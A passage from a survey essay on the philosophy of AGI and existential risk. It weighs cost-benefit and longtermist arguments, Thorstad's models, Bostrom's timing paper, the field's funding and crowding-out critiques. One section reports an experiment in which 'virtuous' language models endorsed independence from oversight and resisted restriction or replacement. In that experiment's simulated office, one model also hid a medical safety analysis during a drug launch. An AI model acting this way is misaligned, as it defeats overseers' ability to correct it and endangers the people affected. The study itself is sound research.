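The shakiest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They have some room for error, because on their cautious figures the package would still break even at about 0.06 points. They also start from a high baseline, combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. To break even, the package has to remove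 only about a thirtieth of the risk over the decade. If the real risk were a tenth as large, it would have to remove about a third.

Most of the money would go on pandemics, including $122 billion for a network that searches waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI accounts for at most $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that sum would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks AGI is a remote danger could still find the spending worthwhile, provided that it can reduce the danger at all.

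This argument avoids a problem that Shulman and Thornley see in the longtermist argument, which they say "overshoots". If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should accept enormous sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay researchers to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would not put up with this for long. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that governments could add refuges for survivors if citizens were willing to pay for them.

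But cost-benefit analysis cannot rank any problem first permanently. Preventing catastrophe competes with every other way of saving lives, and it would rank lower once governments had paid for the cheapest measures. The calculation also counts only deaths. It would show no loss if people lost control of their future to machines but went on living comfortably, an outcome that many people who worry about AGI fear.

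### Thorstad's challenge to the long-run case

The argument for putting existential risk first by a wide margin therefore still depends on the long-run future. Thorstad accepts his opponents' expected-value reasoning but argues that the long-run future adds much less to their case than people suppose, and least for those who think the danger is greatest.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, makes each century of human existence worth the same amount, v. Each century also carries the same risk r of a catastrophe, after which nothing of value happens. The expected value of the future is then

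v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 per cent, this infinite sum comes to only 4v, because humanity is unlikely to last long.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival brings this century's value, v, and the expected value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore

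fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out of the gain. If r is 20 per cent, a proportional cut f of 10 per cent lowers the risk to 18 per cent and raises the chance of survival by 2 points. Survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If r were 2 per cent, the same proportional cut would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival would be worth 50v, so the gain would still be 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk altogether would gain only v.

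A tenth of v, or a tenth of all the good in a century of human life, is still a great deal. But it is far below Bostrom's figures, and a small project that cut the risk by a trillionth would gain only a trillionth of v. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. A *Summary* of his later paper *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* describes a related complaint, that leading calculations confuse the risk in one century with the risk over the whole future, even though a long future requires people to survive every century of it.

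Some changes to the model help his opponents very little. If r is 20 per cent, an action that cuts the risk by 10 per cent in every century forever, which is a demanding assumption, gains five-ninths of v. With the same r, if the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut gains 4.5v.

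Faster growth is harder for Thorstad to dismiss. A commenter on his forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* proposed that value might rise sharply as civilisation learned to use far more energy, then level off at a very high level. If every century after this one were worth a million times as much as this one, the same 10 per cent cut would gain about 80,000v, even if the risk stayed at 20 per cent. The result fv therefore depends on each future century being roughly as valuable as this one. Thorstad discusses very optimistic growth in an appendix, but people who expect humanity to settle other star systems will find the simple model irrelevant.

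### If the danger is temporary

In *The Precipice*, Ord answers by comparing humanity to a traveller on a narrow path beside a precipice, where the danger is high now but will fall if the traveller gets past. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, and agrees that it could rescue the astronomical value thesis.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in this century and the next, and 0.1 per cent in every century after that. The chance of surviving both dangerous centuries is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent, to 18 per cent, raises that chance to 0.82 × 0.8, or 65.6 per cent. The safe future is worth 999v, so a 1.6-point increase in the chance of reaching it is worth about 16v, which is 160 times the gain from the same cut under constant risk. (A draft of Thorstad's paper gives 160 centuries in the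 text, but his formula and table both give 16.) The table shows the gain from the same cut for different lengths of the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad explains the pattern with an example. A person with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if she survives, should do almost anything to improve her chances. If she faces the same daily risk for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper says that the hypothesis requires fewer than 50 centuries of high risk, followed by a risk of less than 1 per cent a century. The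 table shows that very large gains require a much shorter period of danger and a much lower risk afterwards.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that some countries already hold more than 5 per cent of the world's population, so a world government would care about at most 20 times as many people as their governments do, which is too small a change to explain so large a drop in risk. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less to gain from extra consumption. Thorstad responds that the worst risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it.

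A constant risk of 20 per cent per century is no more natural an assumption. At that rate, humanity would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving the last two thousand years. If the risk is that high now, it must have risen recently, and the claim that it will stay high for ever is also a prediction.

Thorstad leaves out the most relevant reason, that AI itself might end the danger. Bostrom (2026) suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an aligned superintelligence could help people avoid war and defend against new biological weapons. If the whole danger lay in this century and the later risk was 0.01 per cent, cutting the danger now by 10 per cent would gain about 200v. For someone who already accepts the threat claim, this is the best available answer to Thorstad. But it requires AGI to suppress every other serious danger for thousands of centuries, which is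 a much bolder forecast than saying people might survive building AGI. Thorstad mentions that a single entity controlling human civilisation could do this, but a regime that powerful and lasting might itself be one of the existential catastrophes on Bostrom's list.

### Tiny probabilities

Expected-value reasoning has another awkward result when the stakes are as large as Bostrom describes. With 10^16 lives to come, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives on average. A government that followed this arithmetic would let 9,000 people die today to achieve that reduction. Philosophers call this willingness to give up a guaranteed good for a minute chance of a vast one "fanaticism", and many take it as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning.

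People who worry about AGI usually reply that their probabilities are not tiny. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is about as large as the chances that lead people to insure their houses, and Shulman and Thornley's argument needs a whole government programme to have only a 1-in-1,000 effect. A single donor or researcher has a much smaller effect than a government, but so does a single voter, and few people think that makes voting fanatical. The reply works for large and obvious measures, but it fails if someone keeps demanding sacrifices for smaller and smaller reductions in risk after those measures have been funded. The most demanding form of the priority claim would require those further sacrifices.

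### Views on which only actual people count

The argument from the number of future lives carries no weight for someone with a person-affecting view. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) lists such views among the grounds for denying that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Others are the fear that our descendants would suffer and the hope that posthuman successors would be wiser and more numerous than we are.

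Nearly everyone who holds the person-affecting view thinks it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to live in agony. Their well-known difficulty is explaining why the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to create someone, while the prospect of a happy life is not a reason to do so. Their opponents have to explain why the present generation shouldn't give up almost everything for the sake of later ones, and neither side has an answer that satisfies the other.

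### The cost of waiting

Shulman and Thornley show that someone who cares only about people now alive can still want to spend heavily to prevent catastrophe. In a 2026 paper on when it would be best to launch superintelligence, Bostrom argues that someone with this person-affecting view may also have reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes.

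In his first, very simple model, people have about 40 years left on average. They would have about 1,400 if superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises average life expectancy if 1,400(1 − x) is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. That limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

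Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls while people wait. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the danger starts out very high and safety research is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if that research moves very fast and useless if it moves very slowly. He expects it to move fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, so in many of his models the best course is to move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before full use. The best delay is somewhat longer when he takes into account that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

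About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is a little under 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If a successful AGI would have saved all of them, then on a simple count of deaths, a year's delay is justified only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If AGI would take decades to end ageing, or would never end it, far fewer people would die because of the delay.

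The comparison with surgery also leaves out a moral problem. A patient chooses her own operation, but the developers of a superintelligence would be imposing its risks on everyone, including people who had refused. Bostrom does discuss conflicts of interest, and he thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Those conflicts make consent harder to obtain, and we can't tell from an average of life expectancies whether anyone has given it.

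The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version complained that the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical difficulty, and that people would nonetheless quote it in support of speed. The reply was that the person-affecting view is only one part of a fuller ethics. Bostrom says in his preface that he had also planned to ask which timing would minimise existential risk, but left that out for length. The paper therefore doesn't withdraw his earlier case for giving existential risk priority, though it shows how much that case depended on counting future people.

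An older model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, supports the same conclusion with less extreme numbers. Its author was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and worried that selfish decision-makers would accept even more.

Bostrom also worries about how a pause would work in practice. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when the pause ended. Several of these problems are reasons to prepare before a pause is needed, and the brief delay that Bostrom favours would need much the same tools that "Pacing the Frontier" asked governments to develop.

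### Whether artificial successors could be "us"

Both sides of this dispute assume they know who counts as part of humanity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks why "us" could not include some AI systems. If it could, we might not have died out in a world of machines. His answer depends on what kind of thing a person is.

According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism, so no electronic machine could be one of us. In its strictest form, the view also implies that we would have gone extinct if humans slowly evolved into a new species that still spoke our languages and read our books. Neither Ord nor Greaves would accept that. Sauchelli considers widening the view to cover any organism suitably related to *Homo sapiens*, but the wider view would still count people as extinct if they survived an environmental disaster by gradually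 replacing everything except their brains with artificial parts.

According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, held together by things like memory, character and intention. Many people find this natural when they imagine surgeons moving their brain into another body, since they expect to wake up in the new one. If a computer could support the right kind of mind, an AI system could be one of us. Strangely, the approach also implies that destroying everyone's memories might count as an existential catastrophe even if every human body survived. Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems qualify, since he is not yet convinced that the right kind of consciousness can exist outside living matter.

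The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns would instead settle the matter by defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". She thinks it may simply matter to us that human bodies go on existing. Sauchelli objects that such a preference needs a stronger justification before it can guide policy. But people rarely justify wanting their own family or language to survive, and it isn't obvious that they need to justify wanting human bodies to survive.

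The priority claim depends less on whether the successors would be us than on whether their lives would be good. A conscious machine might have a life worth living without being one of us, and a mind much like ours might fill the future with misery. If good artificial lives count as much as good human ones, as they do from the impartial point of view that Greaves described, much of the ethics of AGI becomes about what kinds of minds to create.

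### What evidence could settle

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers can find out whether an extra year of work makes AI systems measurably safer, and doctors can find out whether AI is bringing treatments for ageing closer. It is much harder to learn whether the risk will stay below 0.1 per cent for thousands of centuries, since nobody can observe those centuries before deciding. It may be harder still to learn whether a machine is conscious, because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

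Other parts would remain even if every fact were known. Suppose two people agree that a ten-year delay would lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent, and that 620 million people whom a successful AGI would have saved would die during the delay. One of them counts only people now alive. Five per cent of about 8 billion is 400 million, which is fewer than 620 million, so she opposes the delay. The other also counts Bostrom's 10^16 future lives. Five per cent of those is 500 trillion, so he thinks that refusing the delay would be a terrible mistake. They already agree about what AI would do, so they could settle their dispute only if one of them changed their mind about whether a person who never exists has lost anything.

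## How existential risk has shaped the philosophy of AGI

Much of the academic writing on the ethics of AGI has assumed the priority claim, whether or not it is true. The most direct evidence is a discourse analysis of that writing, which Graham published in *AI & Society* in 2022. Graham examined which moral positions the writers shared and which they disputed. The study starts from the sociological idea that moral views can win for social reasons as well as good ones. John Evans described such a case in 2002. In the debate over editing human genes, theologians argued about what the technology was for, while scientists took an aim as given and asked only how to reach it. As theologians lost influence to scientists, the debate shifted toward means.

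### What academic writers on AGI discuss

In 2019 Graham searched Engineering Village, a database used by engineers and computer scientists, and PhilPapers, which philosophers use. Each text had to be about ethics and contain the term "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence" or "high-level machine intelligence". The search produced 81 articles and books, with 38 from Engineering Village, 39 from PhilPapers and 4 from both.

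Graham tagged every passage that took an ethical position, merged the tags over several rounds into a few broad debates, and kept the seven that seemed most important. The technical and philosophical writers agreed on four: existential risk, duties to future generations, the link between morality and consciousness, and what will count as human if people merge with machines. Graham concluded that "existential risk is the paradigm for AGI ethics". Both groups wanted to prevent the worst outcomes first and think about the benefits later.

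The technical and philosophical writers disagreed about who should govern AGI. The technical writers wanted more power for technical experts, whom they trusted more than politicians facing the next election. The philosophical writers preferred wider public participation, and some doubted that anyone could be an expert on AGI before it existed.

The technical writers were friendlier to moral rules, which they saw as a barrier against disaster, than the philosophical writers, who worried that a clever machine would find the loopholes. This surprised Graham, who had expected the technical writers to be utilitarians (who judge acts by their results) and the philosophers to prefer deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties). Both groups criticised utilitarianism, partly because it lets a gain cancel out an equal loss. Beckers, one of the philosophical writers, imagines a button that is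 equally likely to break a stranger's leg or to heal someone's broken one, and thinks pressing it is plainly wrong.

The last dispute was about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. The technical writers were more hopeful that AGI could discover such truths. They pointed out that nearly all societies prohibit certain acts, such as murder. The philosophical writers feared what a machine might do if people told it to look for moral facts and there were none.

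Graham has stronger evidence for the agreement than for the disagreements. Graham sorted texts by database rather than by the author's training, so the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy appears on both sides of the dispute about rules, making much the same complaint each time. One person also did all the reading and sorting, and another reader might have grouped the tags into different debates.

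The search terms may have exaggerated the prominence of existential risk. One of them, "superintelligence", is the title of Bostrom's book, and people who use the word are often worried about superintelligence itself. A critic who thinks "AGI" is an empty marketing term might avoid all four terms. The study also counted a theme as present if a single paragraph argued for it, so an article mainly about something else could count towards existential risk. And the search took place more than three years before ChatGPT, when philosophers had to imagine nearly everything about general AI. The study is good evidence that existential risk dominated the older literature, but not that it still does.

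### "Philosophy with a deadline"

Bostrom defended this order of priorities in *Superintelligence*, where he called the problem "philosophy with a deadline". He argued that a discovery's value lies in people having the answer sooner, since someone else would usually have made the same discovery later. For most problems in philosophy and mathematics, this makes little difference. If all goes well, more capable minds will exist one day and have a better chance of solving them. But if people need to know how to make AGI safe, they need to know before they build it.

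*Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's guide to the last chapter of the book, lists two further tests: the work should be valuable on many moral views and in many possible futures, and extra effort should make a real difference to the result. The guide's readers also discuss a colleague's joke, quoted by Bostrom, that a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, proves the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it.

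On this view, philosophers should prioritize questions by how soon people will need the answers rather than by how deep the questions are. They should study how a machine acquires its goals long before they study whether numbers exist.

Some people doubted that there was a deadline, or that anyone could usefully work towards it. The same guide reprints an interview with Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who compared preventing evil AI to preventing overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might arise in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively and was more worried about jobs. One reader replied that people would easily notice Mars filling up, but they might not notice when safety research becomes possible, or that moment might come too late. Ng's objection is also weaker now that researchers can run experiments on systems that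 make plans and use tools.

A harder problem for Bostrom is that people may not be able to postpone some of the eternal questions. He wants humanity to have competent successors who can do its philosophy, but people need some idea of what good ethics is to judge whether those successors are competent at it. Another reader of the book concluded that its hardest questions were about what "value" means. That reader accepted the deadline for philosophy, but thought an ideal world would extend it by slowing down science until philosophy caught up.

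People also need to settle, before AGI exists, who may decide to build it and who will own what it produces. Those questions are urgent by Bostrom's own test too, so the deadline doesn't automatically put extinction first.

### Old questions with new stakes

Philosophers have long argued about whether reason alone can motivate anyone to be moral, as Kant thought and Hume denied. The orthogonality thesis, which is close to Hume's view, turned this old dispute about human motives into one on which human survival might depend. Some technical writers in Graham's collection took the other side. In 2008 Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj suggested that Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on rules they could want everyone to follow, would emerge naturally in a machine once it could reason formally. If they were right, making a machine more intelligent would also make it safer.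 A philosopher can defend that idea as more plausible than the alternative, but a developer would need to be nearly certain of it before relying on it.

The same pressure changed what some writers wanted from a moral theory. András Kornai wrote in 2014 that he was looking only for "guidelines that are strong enough to stave off existential threat", not a complete system of ethics. Philosophers usually test a moral theory by whether it gives the right answer in all kinds of cases, including promises, friendships and small lies. A theory could meet Kornai's standard without addressing any of these.

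Moral uncertainty also became more pressing, because people would have to choose goals for a powerful machine without agreeing about ethics. Bostrom discussed having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, so that its makers would not have to decide. In 2021 the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that Bostrom founded, published a report by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord on a "parliamentary approach". In an imaginary parliament, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. Someone deciding whether to eat meat could use the same procedure, so work done with existential risk in mind can be useful to people who have no interest in AGI.

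Gordon Worley applied similar thinking to moral realism in 2018. If developers wrongly assume that moral facts exist, their machine might find nothing to guide it when human values conflict, or it might treat arbitrary claims as facts. Worley compares how dangerous each mistake would be, so his point holds whichever side has the better arguments. This is a sensible way to design a machine, but it doesn't settle whether moral facts exist.

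Focusing on existential risk adds to the debate about machine consciousness but also leaves things out. Graham found that the two groups agreed mainly that they were unsure what consciousness is. They cared about it because a conscious machine might be responsible for its actions and might suffer. Considering the long-run future greatly increases the amount of suffering at issue, since copying software costs almost nothing and the future could contain enormous numbers of artificial minds. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued in 2017 that if even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would exceed all the suffering in Earth's history so far. Yampolskiy concluded, for present research, that experiments on an AGI able to suffer would be unethical. That is awkward for people who worry about extinction, who want researchers to test such systems, restrict them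 and change their goals.

### Virtue or obedience

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, studied this conflict experimentally. They trained language models with constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites answers to fit written principles, and the model in training learns from the rewritten answers. They used three sets of principles. The "virtuous" set, drawn from modern followers of Aristotle, encouraged honesty, justice, the pursuit of excellence and a sense of one's own dignity. The "subordinate" set, drawn from Aristotle's account of the natural slave, called for the model to take its aims from human authority. The "generic" set called for it to be helpful and harmless.

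They then asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements about matters such as gaining power or escaping human oversight. The table gives the share of a small model's answers that counted as risky after the largest amount of general safety training.

| Kind of statement | Virtuous | Generic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 kinds | 48.8% | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Independence from oversight | 50.0% | 28.3% | 3.3% |
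| Acquiring power | 31.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Becoming more creative | 85.0% | 88.3% | 43.3% |

The subordinate model was clearly the least risky, but the overall difference between the virtuous and generic models could be due to chance. The result for oversight is the most troubling, because the virtuous and generic models differed most there and the difference would matter most. The totals are less meaningful because they count a wish to become more creative as a danger to humanity. Before any of this training, the model gave risky answers 64.7 per cent of the time, so even the training in virtue made it safer by this measure.

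Obedience had a drawback, because the subordinate models were more willing to help with things like cybercrime and weapons. Del Pinal and colleagues also tested larger models in simulated offices. The virtuous ones resisted more often when staff tried to restrict or replace them, and the subordinate ones more often carried out harmful orders. But the virtuous models did not reliably avoid harm either. In one transcript, a virtuous model at an invented drug company, on an executive's orders, released a new drug despite a written warning from the chief medical officer and left her safety analysis out of the launch materials.

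The paper's title overstates what the experiment shows. Del Pinal and colleagues say that their measure covers traits that would make a very capable machine more independent and better able to control people, but does not show what goals the machine would have. They add that if existential risk includes a person using an obedient AI to make biological weapons, the virtuous machine would probably be safer. Still, the experiment shows how the existential-risk framing changes a question. Aristotle's followers regard resistance to arbitrary interference as part of a good life for a rational being, but here it counts against the machine.

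### Questions with less room

Concentrating on extinction makes some distinctions look unimportant. Graham uses "AGI" to cover AGI, superintelligence and high-level machine intelligence, arguing that all three raise the same moral concern, a machine more intelligent than people. Yet one definition of high-level machine intelligence requires only that a system do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and such a system could still be far from exceeding people at everything. A philosopher of mind would also ask whether intelligence is a single thing that a machine could have more of. The argument for catastrophe often assumes that it is, so the question matters even to people who care only about survival.

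Graham's collection treats legitimacy mostly as a dispute about who would manage the danger best, but someone could be the best manager of a danger and still have no right to impose it on others. A few writers looked beyond this dispute. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that a well-controlled machine might serve only a small group, and Brundage warned in 2014 that solving the ethics of the machine would not guarantee a good result for society.

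For a time, the field's own institutions studied labour. In 2011 an Oxford programme connected with the Future of Humanity Institute began work on the impact of future technology. Two of its researchers, Michael Osborne and Carl Benedikt Frey, the critic of Good's "last invention", produced the well-known estimate that automation might threaten 47 per cent of jobs. Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at the institute, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the work then passed to researchers in other Oxford programmes that specialised in employment. The institute meant to operate this way, starting work on neglected subjects and handing them over once other people took them seriously.

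### Who works with whom

Computer scientists are similarly divided between AI safety, which focuses on loss of control and catastrophe, and AI ethics, which focuses on fairness, accountability and present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure this division in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. Only 9.5 per cent of these contained keywords from both lists, and the rest were split almost equally between the two communities.

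Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of the links between co-authors joined two people from the same community. If authors had chosen their partners without regard to community, the figure would have been about half.

The method exaggerates the separation, however. Roytburg and Miller assigned each author to a community based on that author's papers, and linked two authors if they had written a paper together. A joint paper therefore helps decide the label of each co-author. Someone with only safety papers can't have written with someone who has only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. So every link across the divide must include someone who has written both kinds of paper. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent have done so, and the published percentages are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller placed each of these people on one side or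 the other.

Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is also less striking than it sounds. They write in the abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the safety and ethics communities, and they kept that wording in the version published in July 2026. Their detailed figures, however, are for authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the community labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, whatever they worked on.

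The distances between authors are better evidence of a real gap. Of the pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent are linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5 per cent if the community labels were assigned at random. But only 15 per cent of pairs within ethics are that close, so ethics researchers are at least as far from one another as they are from safety researchers.

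Co-authorship shows only who has worked together, and people can influence each other for years by reading, citing or arguing with each other without writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller, who want to bring the two communities together, acknowledge this. Their study also provides little information about philosophers, who often write alone and publish in journals and books that it leaves out. Their category of "safety" differs from existential risk, since its keywords include "truthfulness" and "jailbreaking" (getting round a model's restrictions).

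In the keyword lists, "power-seeking" is a safety term, while "power asymmetry", "labor rights" and "job automation" are ethics terms. So a researcher who asks whether a machine might seize power and one who asks how much power its owner already has would probably be counted in different communities.

### Who paid for the philosophy

Bostrom's institute opened in 2005 with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Besides Bostrom, the institute had only three salaried researchers. Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to study "less relevant topics just to pay the bills". Around 2010 they decided that enhancement mattered less than global catastrophes and AI, and most of them stopped working on it. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and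 its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

Larger sums came later from effective altruism, a movement that studies how people can do the most good with their money and time. By July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Future of Humanity Institute*, the institute had received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The institute had turned to AI before most of this money arrived, so the grants helped the work grow but do not explain why it began. The institute closed in April 2024. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, citing Sandberg, attributes the closure to bureaucratic hurdles. Other organisations also paid philosophers to work on the subject. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, and the Center for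 AI Safety ran a fellowship for philosophers in 2023.

A supporter can say that this money corrected a bias. Academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear place in one discipline, and existential risk had none of these. In 2013 Bostrom complained that a large database of academic papers held 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. The institute's early years show that ordinary academic funding also influences what philosophers study. Without private donors, its staff might have kept writing about enhancement, whether or not they thought it was the most important subject.

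A sceptic can reply that the donors replaced one bias with another. If most of the money for the philosophy of AGI comes from people who accept the priority claim, young philosophers will learn which questions lead to jobs, even if no donor interferes with a conclusion. Bostrom's last chapter openly recommended building a network of discerning donors and shaping the field's culture while it was young. Some critics go further and object to the donors' ideology.

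Thorstad's work is evidence against the simplest version of this complaint, because his challenge to the case for putting existential risk first came out of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which also depended on effective altruist money. But Thorstad argued on his opponents' own terms. A philosopher who thought the main question about AGI was who has the right to build it would have needed the same donors to fund a different subject, and Thorstad's example doesn't show whether they would have.

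## The objection that existential risk crowds out present problems

Many critics believe that talk of extinction crowds out other problems by taking attention, money or political effort away from them. These critics want more of those resources to go to present harms, meaning those that AI already causes or will soon cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and use in war. Donors can influence which questions philosophers study, and loud warnings can influence what journalists and lawmakers discuss.

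The argument intensified in September 2026, when a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites the data scientist David Shor, who says 64 per cent of voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

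Critics often run five complaints together:

- People have limited attention, and extinction takes up attention that present harms need.
- Talk of extinction serves the AI companies.
- It rests on an objectionable ideology.
- It gives authority to the wrong experts.
- "AGI" is too vague a term to organise research or policy.

Most of these complaints concern the priority claim and could be correct even if AGI is very dangerous. Some critics also reject the threat claim. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, says that misinformation is a serious risk but extinction largely isn't a credible one. Someone who agrees with her will think any time spent on extinction is wasted, whether or not it takes attention from present problems. The complaints matter more to people who think the danger is real and have to decide how much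 else to neglect because of it.

### Harms that are already happening

At the start of the war in Iran, on 28 February 2026, two missile strikes hit a school in the city of Minab and killed 156 people. The second killed children and teachers who had taken shelter in a prayer hall. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column, cites a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's overreliance on AI, particularly Palantir's Maven system, was a major factor, along with outdated intelligence about the site. American planners were rushing to identify about 1,000 targets and had little time to check them. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The US government has never taken responsibility.

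The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a similar use of AI in Gaza in a 2024 report for +972 Magazine. According to The Nation, he found that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to list people to kill, and usually attacked them at night, at home with their families. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked when they entered their homes. Neither the people listed nor the relatives killed with them could dispute the listing.

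Civilian harms are less dramatic and often harder to see. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) describes a preliminary study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race, ethnicity or gender. The researchers called for thorough testing before hospitals use such tools in clinical care. Such testing is the best remedy available, because a patient sees only one answer and cannot easily tell that someone else with the same symptoms would have received a better one.

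Remedies work better when a mistake is visible and someone has to answer for it. In 2023, for example, a US federal court imposed a $5,000 fine over a brief, filed in an airline injury case, that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers already had a duty not to mislead the court, so it could impose the fine without a theory of AI.

People can also suffer because the data used to train a system leaves them out. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2018 World Economic Forum report that the average American household can generate a data point every six seconds. In Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people had no internet access, the average household generated none. Developers who train a medical or financial system on such data may build one that works badly for Mozambicans without deciding to exclude them.

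No machine pursued a goal of its own in any of these cases. The Nation stresses that the systems in Gaza followed human orders, so making AI perfectly obedient would not have saved anyone there. It might have made things worse, since Del Pinal and colleagues' subordinate models were more likely to help with weapons. More capable AI could increase the same harms by producing longer target lists faster, so people who care about present harms have their own reason to worry about AGI.

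The cases show that present harms are serious, but not that talk of extinction made anyone neglect them. No government is willing to answer to the families in Minab, and governments refused to admit wartime killings long before anyone worried about AGI. A critic who claims crowding out has to show that the attention given to extinction would otherwise have gone to people like these families and done some good.

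### Whether one danger takes attention from another

Jecker and colleagues begin with a Buddhist story about a hare that hears a fruit fall, decides the earth is ending, and starts a stampede. The other animals are in real danger, but only because they are running towards the sea. Jecker and colleagues think talk of extinction affects debates about AI in a similar way. The idea is so dramatic that people repeat it and give it more weight than the evidence supports, while they give less weight to threats they could act on now. They also cite the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, as conceding that his view would move resources from present concerns such as global poverty to preventing existential risk.

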